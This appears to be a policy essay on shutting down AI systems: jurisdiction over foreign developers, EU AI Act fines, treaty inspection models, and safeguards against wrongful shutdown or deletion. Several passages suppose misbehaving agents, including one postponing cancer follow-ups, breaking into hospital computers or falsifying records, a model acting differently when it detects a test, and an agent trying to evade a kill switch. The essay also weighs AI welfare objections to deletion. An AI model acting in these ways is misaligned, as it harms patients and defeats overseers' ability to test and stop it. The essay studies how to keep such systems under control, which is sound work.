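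A power to terminate the system at any time for any reason would somewhat weaken Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because trade encourages peace only if the system can expect to be around for the next bargain. A pause that preserves its weights and property would do much less damage. If their model is right, it supports narrow grounds for termination more than it supports giving the system a veto.

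It is too early to rely on that model, because it describes systems far more independent than a hospital's booking agent and nobody has tested it on them. Utah and Idaho have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI. A fair hearing doesn't require personhood, because the provider can give the regulator the logs, its own arguments and even the system's explanation of what it did, as long as the system stays off while the regulator considers them.

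## Can the right be enforced against firms that operate across borders?

A state can enforce a stop against a foreign AI company only if it controls something the company needs, such as customers, staff, money or data centres. Passing a law that applies to the company is much easier. International lawyers therefore distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe (the authority to make binding rules) from jurisdiction to enforce (the authority to make someone obey them).

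In the *Lotus* case (1927), which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that international law leaves states a lot of freedom to make rules about events abroad, but that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Belgium could order a Californian company to shut down a hospital's booking agent, but it couldn't send police to San Francisco to enforce the order.

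### Four grounds for giving an order

States usually justify commands to foreign companies on one or more of these grounds:

- territory: a state governs the people and equipment on its soil, so Ireland can regulate a data centre in Dublin whoever owns it
- nationality: a state can give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they operate
- effects: a state can regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home
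- market access: a state can set conditions for selling to its residents

The United States can rely on the first two against most leading developers. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale. Other countries mostly must rely on effects or market access.

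The EU AI Act relies mainly on market access. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. A company in Ohio that used an agent to schedule Belgian patients could therefore have duties under the Act even without an office in Europe. This resembles the effects ground, except that nobody has to show harm.

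A measure under Article 93 to restrict or recall a model covers only the EU market, so the company can still offer the model everywhere else.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House of Representatives bill, is less clear about its reach. Its definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality, so a large Chinese developer might qualify. The bill would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but doesn't specify whether the department could order a foreign company to stop serving customers abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the drafters should settle this.

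### A representative with documents but no switch

A regulator also needs someone to receive its orders. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a model provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU already requires such representatives under its privacy law and its rules for online platforms and medical devices.

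The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documents for ten years, give the AI Office information on request and cooperate with the authorities, according to the text of the article published by the Future of Life Institute. The authorities can send their demands to the representative instead of the provider. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence don't need a representative unless the model presents systemic risks.

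None of this lets the representative stop the model. It may be a law firm that can do little more than keep documents and email the provider. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the Commission, but it also removes the Commission's local contact just when it may need to deliver an urgent order. The law would work better if the representative had to stay until the provider appointed a successor.

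Model providers' representatives also seem not to face fines. Article 99, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for fines on the representatives of high-risk system providers, but Article 101 provides for fines only on model providers.

### What a state can use against an unwilling company

Excluding a company from a market works well when the company wants to stay in it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI, which had a representative in Europe but no office in the EU, blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It then made changes the authority had asked for and restored the service four weeks later.

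The same authority had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores of Apple and Google, which both have substantial business at stake in Europe. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's latest model.

Local staff and assets give a state more direct leverage. In August 2024, the social network X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute with a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, over accounts he had ordered it to block. He told X to name a legal representative. When it didn't, he had Brazilian internet carriers block the site, and he took money for unpaid fines from the accounts of X and of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. X named a representative, paid its fines and came back online in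 October. Brazil won without help from American courts, although making one company pay another's fines is hard to defend as a general practice.

A fine may be impossible to collect from a firm with no local assets. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, so the European Commission would have to look for a Californian developer's assets in Europe, such as bank accounts or payments that European customers still owe.

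A state can also order cloud companies and data centres on its territory to cut off a model. This works even if the developer refuses to cooperate, but the developer may be able to move the model to servers in another country within hours. Export controls on chips work much more slowly. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. These controls can limit what a developer can run next year, but very few countries have this leverage, because most make nothing that chip manufacturers couldn't buy elsewhere.

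### How large are the fines?

The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Filings for Anthropic's share sale make it possible to compare these fines with a leading developer's revenue. The company took in $16.96 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that it took in only $4.585 billion in all of 2025.

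| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it, at its third-quarter average |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine imposed in 2026 (3% of 2025 turnover) | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU fine imposed in 2027 (3% of 2026 turnover, if the fourth quarter matches the third) | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, for each day of defying an order | $20 million | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, for each violation on each day | $10 million | 1 hour 18 minutes |

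The first two rows assume that "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law. If so, the maximum fine for the same offence would be about eleven times higher in January 2027 than in December 2026. Article 101 sets no daily rate, so a company that had already paid the maximum would face no further fine for defying the Commission for another week, unless the Commission opened a new case. The proposed American fine would keep growing and exceed the 2027 EU maximum after about 75 days.

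The daily figure is a rough guide. It is an average, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so the figure was probably too low by December. It also covers every product, whereas an order might concern only one model. Figures for companies that don't publish accounts are less reliable. Investors put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion until a correction lowered it to about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026). That lowers OpenAI's daily revenue from $192 million to $137 million.

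Revenue isn't profit, either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, or about $6 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would hurt more than it appears to in the table. But it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, as Nolan reports, enough to pay the fine for twenty years.

Losing a market could cost a firm more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (an invented share), exclusion would cost it about $37 million a day, and the loss would exceed the maximum 2026 fine in less than four days. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful violations a crime, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). The risk of a criminal conviction might deter an executive who would let the company pay $10 million.

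### What courts have done with worldwide orders

Courts have already had to decide whether one country can make an internet company act worldwide. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a distributor's websites from its search results in every country. The distributor had been selling a copy of a product made by a Canadian manufacturer it used to work with. The manufacturer won court orders against the distributor, which ignored them and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but the distributor moved its material to new pages.

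Google then persuaded a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, but a Canadian judge refused its request to lift the order. American law protected Google from having to remove the pages, but it did not prohibit Google from removing them.

European judges have been more cautious. France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing certain links about people from its European sites alone. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the European Court of Justice held that EU law required removal across the EU, with measures to discourage people there from finding the links through foreign versions of the site. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, the court held that EU law didn't prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove insults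 to a politician worldwide, as long as the order respected international law.

Australia tried a worldwide order in 2024, after a man stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney. Its online safety regulator told X to remove videos of the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but people could get around the block with software that hid their location, so the regulator obtained a temporary injunction requiring X to hide them worldwide. Three weeks later a federal judge refused to extend it. He thought worldwide removal went beyond the "reasonable steps" the statute required, since Australia would be deciding what people in every other country could see. He also doubted that an American court would enforce the order. The regulator dropped the case in June.

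Courts are therefore more willing to act worldwide against something that is unlawful almost everywhere, such as selling a stolen design, than against material that many countries allow. An order to withdraw a frontier model worldwide would look more like the Australian case, because most people use the model lawfully and their own governments may want them to keep it.

Blocking a video in Australia protects most Australians from seeing it, but blocking an AI model there does not stop an agent in another country from breaking into an Australian hospital's computers. A court in the affected country therefore has a better reason to order action abroad against an agent than against a video. It could keep the order narrow by requiring the developer to suspend only the account behind the attack, wherever that account is.

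### One agent, four states

Suppose a company in state A develops a model and serves it from a data centre in state B. An outsourcing firm in state C uses the model to run an agent that manages bookings for hospitals in several countries. At a hospital in state D, the agent starts postponing cancer follow-ups. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume each state has a suitable law.

| State | Whom it can order | How fast | What stops |
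|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | Hours | The outsourcing firm's access to the model, or everyone's |
| B | The data centre | Hours, once officials find the right servers | Everything on those servers, until the developer moves the model elsewhere |
| C | The outsourcing firm | Hours to days | The agent, at every hospital it serves |
| D | Its own hospital | Minutes to hours | The agent's access to that hospital's bookings |
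| D | The developer or the outsourcing firm | Weeks or months, if they resist | Whatever the companies agree to stop, or D can force them to |

State D has suffered the harm and has the least power over the companies, but it can still protect its patients quickly because its hospital can close the agent's account without asking anyone abroad. That wouldn't be enough if the agent had created other accounts or were attacking the hospital from outside. Officials in D would then need help from C, which can reach the firm running the agent, or from A, which can reach the developer.

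State A might refuse to help, or forbid the developer to obey D. This is unlikely if D only wants the developer to stop serving customers in D, since A has little reason to object. Conflict is more likely if D orders a worldwide shutdown while A's hospitals or armed forces are using the model. The developer would then probably obey A, where its executives live and most of its assets are, and accept a fine in D or leave D's market. D would therefore often achieve more with an order limited to its own territory than with a worldwide one.

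Inspection orders are more likely to cause a conflict. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If A had a similar law and the agent's logs were there, the developer couldn't lawfully hand them over to D without A's approval. D's hospital should therefore keep its own copy of the logs.

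Laws that forbid companies from obeying foreign orders can include exceptions. Since 1996 the EU has prohibited European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, but a company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. An AI law in A could make a similar exception for foreign orders that meet minimum standards, such as written reasons and a right of appeal.

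### When someone else holds the switch

State D also has the opposite problem, because State A can stop a model on which D's hospitals depend. The June directive cut off foreign customers from two Anthropic models. They could still use the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Fortune (2026). An order against the whole company would have cut them off from those too.

The order can also come from outside the supplier's home country. In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, though neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi, and service resumed about a week after it stopped. India had some leverage because Microsoft does a lot of business there. A small country might have had to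 wait much longer.

Requiring the servers to be inside a country's borders doesn't solve this. If a company from country A owns a data centre in country D, A can still order the company to switch off the model running there. D could order the company to keep it running, but D's officials can't operate the model without the developer's passwords and updates.

D's hospitals would be safer with a second supplier from another country, or with a downloaded model on their own machines. But A couldn't stop a downloaded model that turned out to be dangerous, so D should have a working shutdown switch of its own, at least for its own territory, before it demands freedom from foreign ones.

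State A can reduce the damage by exempting foreign hospitals from an order until they have moved to a fallback, unless the hospitals' own use is the source of the danger. If there is time, it should also warn other governments before the order takes effect. This is also in A's interest, because countries that fear a sudden cut-off will look for suppliers that A can't control.

### What treaties could add

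A state can consent in advance, by treaty, to acts that foreign officials couldn't otherwise carry out on its territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspectors need to give only twelve hours' notice before arriving in the country. But the host can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so about five days may pass between the notice and the inspection.

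Inspectors who arrive five days after a request may still catch violations at a chemical plant, which is hard to move or clean. An AI developer would have ample time in those five days to delete logs or copy the weights to another country. An AI treaty would need to require developers to preserve evidence from the moment of the request, and might also need equipment installed beforehand that keeps records the developer can't change.

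Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear inspectors can generally visit a location on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice or less. An AI inspectorate with staff permanently based at large data centres could work similarly.

States sometimes refuse inspections anyway. In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, so the twelve-hour rule is untested. The 1998 American statute that implements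 the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. A president would be at least as tempted to use a similar exception for a frontier model that the armed forces relied on.

For an emergency stop, the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime may be a better model than either weapons treaty. Each member must have a contact point available day and night. One member can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, and the second must keep the data for at least sixty days while the first prepares a formal request to see it. An AI treaty could handle pauses the same way. State D would send A the details of the harmful account, A would order the developer to suspend it for perhaps 48 hours, and D could use that time to present its evidence. A would keep the final decision, which might make governments more willing to sign.

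China isn't a member of the cybercrime convention. Its main new link with the United States on AI is an incident channel, which Washington announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi. According to Axios, the two countries also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The channel could help if an agent running in one country attacked computers in the other, because the government of the country attacked could quickly say that it didn't regard the attack as deliberate and ask for the agent to be stopped. But a government can refuse a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to speak to him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries should test the channel with regular exercises, including one in which the official who answers doesn't know the company involved.

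Companies can sometimes act across borders without a treaty. Every computer infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of internet addresses each day and checked some of them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only a few of the addresses to regain control of the computers. A voluntary coalition worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses first. In 2009 a new version began generating 50,000 addresses a day under the national domains of more than a hundred countries, and the coalition had to persuade the registries one by one to cooperate.

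Most of the registries cooperated, which made it much harder for the author to use the infected machines. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one computer to another, and the coalition had no authority to clean other people's machines. Millions were still infected more than a year later. The registries had given up very little by cooperating, since hardly anyone wanted addresses made of random letters. A cloud company asked to switch off a paying customer's agent would have more to lose, and without a legal order it might reasonably worry that the customer would sue.

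## What protects against wrongful or abusive shutdown?

An order to stop an AI system can hurt people even when it is justified, and AI laws contain few safeguards against unjustified orders. General administrative and constitutional law provide some protection, mostly by letting a company challenge the order after the system has stopped.

### How a stop does harm

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The crash was an accident, but a sudden order to shut down a widely used AI model could have similar effects. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single frontier model, because they have less money to invest in several. A shutdown might therefore harm a small clinic more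 than a large hospital chain.

The damage from a shutdown can continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill would probably have caused some of this even without the suspension.

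A halt can also leave a system in a dangerous state. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine to supply air, the air brakes lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

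People may also misuse a stopping power deliberately. A government could use it to punish a company that criticised it, or to silence a chatbot before an election. According to Reason, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because government control might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. A competitor could falsely report that a rival's model had concealed its actions. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, but a conviction wouldn't necessarily repay the rival's losses.

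Attackers may target the shutdown mechanism itself, because whoever controls it can cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash. Satellite data suggested that the aircraft had followed a similar path to the first one that crashed, but investigators hadn't yet established the cause. The order took effect immediately and covered every 737 MAX flown by US airlines or in US airspace. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

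The FAA set no date for the aircraft to return, and it didn't require the accident investigations to finish first. Perez observes that the fleet could fly again only with proof that the danger was gone. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one. In November 2020, twenty months after the grounding, the FAA replaced the ban with a directive listing the work each aircraft needed before its next flight, including new software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a test flight. Pilots also needed new training.

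Anthropic's two models went through a shorter version of this process in June 2026, including government validation of the fix. Perez notes that no statute required these steps, so a less cooperative government could have kept the models shut down without stating the conditions for restoring them.

Re-approving a model is harder than re-approving an aircraft in one respect. Engineers can recreate the same sensor fault as often as they like, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Fewer than 400 of these aircraft were also in service, and airlines could fly other types instead, whereas hospitals that had built their booking systems around one model might not have a substitute ready.

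### Safeguards in the order of a stop

The order grounding the 737 MAX had a legal basis and a clear route back to service. Most AI laws lack at least one of these, though existing rules and bills contain parts of what an order to stop an AI system would need.

| Safeguard | Closest rule or bill | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | EU AI Act, Article 15: high-risk systems must resist tampering, from December 2027 at the earliest | A way to check that an order is genuine |
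| Stated reasons | EU product rules: the authority must give exact grounds | An American equivalent written for AI |
| Least disruptive measure | AI Kill Switch Act: the order must be proportionate to the incident | A duty to weigh the harm the stop would cause |
| Fallback service | AI Kill Switch Act: Homeland Security would consider requiring backups | A duty to keep essential services going without AI |
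| Preserved records | China's 2026 rules on human-like AI; AI Kill Switch Act | A general duty in European or American law |
| Expiry | US Clean Air Act: emergency orders last up to sixty days | A time limit written for AI stops |
| Prompt review | EU product rules; AI Kill Switch Act | A deadline for the court's decision |
| Conditions for restart | Aviation law, as with the 737 MAX | A rule on who may restart an AI system, and on what evidence |

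Someone could use a convincing forged order to exploit the kind of time pressure Anthropic faced in June. To guard against this, the government could give companies a list of the officials who may sign such orders. Each order could also carry a digital signature for the company to check with the separate verification system that Perez proposes.

A shutdown order should state its reasons, because a company can't fix or contest a fault nobody has described. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even the legal basis of the June order was uncertain, because it is unsettled whether giving someone remote access to a model counts as exporting it (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

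EU authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure against an AI system. They must normally let the company respond first. In urgent cases, they can act before hearing the company, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The AI Act extends these rights to model providers. The bill from the US House of Representatives would instead require the Homeland Security Secretary to report to Congress on what prompted each order. Congress might catch an abusive order that way, but the company also needs to know the reasons.

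When a fault is specific, the remedy can be limited to it. The US road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. Tools for stopping AI agents are becoming similarly selective. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can stop one request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but buyers should test that claim before relying on it.

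Some stops will still be broad, and some will fail. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum level of essential services during an interruption. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to sort patients by urgency, but not to restore every online booking. Existing rules on emergency planning don't require these organisations to manage without AI. The supervising authority would also need its own plan, since it might use the system it has to stop.

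Perez would also delay certain actions so that people can still undo them if a stop comes late. A bank might hold a large transfer before settling it, and a deleted file might remain recoverable for a week. He would delay only actions harmful enough to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting would itself be dangerous. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. Individuals would have a right to keep copies of their important medical and financial records where no agent can reach them. The copies would also help after a mistaken stop, because staff could work from them.

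An expiry date puts the burden on the authority to justify a longer stop. Perez's proposal allows renewals, and the FAA could easily have justified one for its 737 MAX order. That order worked without an expiry date, and an early expiry without renewal might have put unrepaired aircraft back in the air. The main risk is that an official forgets to renew, so the statute could require the company to give several days' warning before it restarts anything.

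Court review protects a company only if officials can't repeat an order after losing. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010), a federal judge blocked the government's suspension of deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the suspension and issued another with the same effect. The judge held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the original suspension. An AI statute should require officials to identify new evidence or correct the fault the court found before they issue a similar order.

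### The limits in the US Constitution

The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy food it considered rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards.

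The later hearing must still be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for fifteen days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, but objected that he could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld immediate orders to halt dangerous mining, partly because mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act's review procedure looks much like the one in *Hodel* and would probably survive a challenge.

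Companies have less protection against improvised orders. Federal export law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. A company in Anthropic's position could still bring constitutional claims, but it would struggle to get a judge to consider the simpler claim that the order was unreasonable.

When the US government orders a company to halt an AI system, it usually doesn't owe the company compensation for taken property. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to compensation, because the government hadn't taken possession of the mines. But when the government seized a coal mine and ran it to avoid a strike, the Court made the government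 pay the owner (*United States v. Pewee Coal*, 1951). By analogy, the government could probably order a company to switch off its model without paying compensation, but would probably have to pay if it took the model for its own use.

Speech claims are less predictable. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals court panel sided with him in 1999, holding that source code can be protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules. A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people don't read them to exchange ideas.

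Judges haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if output is protected, an order to shut down a model because of dangerous conduct may be lawful. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. Shutting down an agent that breaks into hospital computers would resemble that closure, but shutting down a chatbot for criticising the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

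Adam Thierer told Reason that a mandatory kill switch for any information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it. A ruling against the Pentagon gives his warning some support. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The finding is preliminary, and a blacklisting isn't a shutdown, but the same reasoning would apply if officials used a safety order as a pretext to punish a company for its speech. Their motive would be hard to prove, which is another reason to require officials to give detailed grounds when they issue an order.

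### Proportionality in the EU

A company can argue more directly in the EU than in the US that an order went too far. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Restrictions on either must be proportionate, meaning they must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. American courts apply no such general test to business regulation.

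European judges still allow precautionary stops. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it might make human infections harder to treat. Pfizer, its only producer, argued that nobody had proved the danger. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002, ruling that authorities could act before a risk was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

Regulators need evidence to justify a broad ban. After finding bird flu in imported birds in 2005, the European Commission suspended imports of wild birds from almost everywhere in the world. In 2013 the EU's General Court held the Commission liable to importers, partly because it hadn't justified such a wide ban. An order to withdraw all of a provider's models because one had misbehaved could fail for the same reason.

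### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose that pausing the agents at 300 hospitals would cost $3 million, and that leaving them running would cost $30 million if they are dangerous. A pause is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 10%, but liability can distort the decision. An official who would have to pay for a needless pause herself might wait until she was certain of the danger. If she would pay nothing for a pause but be blamed for any harm, she might order one at a 1% chance of danger, when the pause would cost $3 million and the expected harm is only $300,000.

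An official who orders a shutdown should have personal immunity for decisions made in good faith, while her agency should pay compensation for unreasonable ones. The agency shouldn't have to treat every false alarm as misconduct. If it pauses systems that each have a 20% chance of being dangerous, on average four in five pauses will turn out to be needless, even though every one was sensible. In the United States, the government is generally immune from damages claims over such discretionary judgements, so Congress would have to create a right to compensation.

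Governments sometimes pay even when the law doesn't require it. In 2011, German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly *E. coli* outbreak, and vegetable sales collapsed across Europe. The EU gave growers more than €200 million. After the 737 MAX was grounded, by contrast, Boeing paid airlines billions of dollars for aircraft they couldn't use. The difference is reasonable, since Boeing had caused the danger and the Spanish growers hadn't.

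AI stops could follow the same principle. A provider whose system was defective would bear its own losses and compensate hospitals for theirs. If the system proved safe and the provider hadn't misled anyone, a public fund could cover the extra costs to the provider and the hospitals, such as staff overtime. The fund should probably not cover lost profits, because these could run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the prospect of paying them could make officials afraid to act. A rival who knowingly made a false report should repay the fund. American copyright law already makes people liable for damage they cause by knowingly making false claims that online material infringes copyright. People who report a danger honestly but mistakenly shouldn't have to pay, or hospitals would stop reporting.

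### Why deleting weights needs stronger grounds

A company can restart a paused model in minutes, but replacing a deleted one might take months and a lot of money, and the replacement wouldn't be identical. The Constitution offers limited protection against this loss. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to order infected cedar trees cut down to save nearby apple orchards without paying for the trees' value. A company ordered to delete a dangerous model might likewise receive no compensation.

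Deletion also destroys evidence. If a model has falsified hospital records, researchers may need its weights to find out why, and whether other models trained the same way have the same fault. The provider may need them to prove that the regulator was wrong. If someone has stolen a copy, defenders could study the original to work out what the stolen one can do.

A ban on using a model can remove most of the danger without deleting anything. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition models and banned it from using facial recognition for five years. The Commission's deletion orders were mainly meant to keep companies from benefiting from data they had misused, which they could still do if they kept the models. A safety regulator could often require the weights to be stored securely instead.

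Stored weights can be stolen, so a court should be able to order deletion if a model is exceptionally dangerous and nobody can store it securely. Independent experts should examine the weights before deletion, in addition to the hearing and appeals that any termination needs.

Some people also object to deletion for the model's own sake. AE Studio's *What Can Humans Kill?*, an essay on ending AI systems that might be conscious, responds to the objection that such a system wouldn't fear being shut down or couldn't suffer. It argues that the law protects people who aren't afraid to die, and that nobody may kill a person without due process merely because that person can't suffer. This shows that a being with a right to life wouldn't lose it by being unafraid or unable to suffer, but not that any AI system has such a right.

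Uncertainty about whether models have welfare is still a modest reason to keep their weights, since storing them costs little compared with training a model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. This concern is a much weaker objection to pausing a system than to deleting it, because a paused system can run again. A pause might even benefit a conscious system if it were suffering while it worked.
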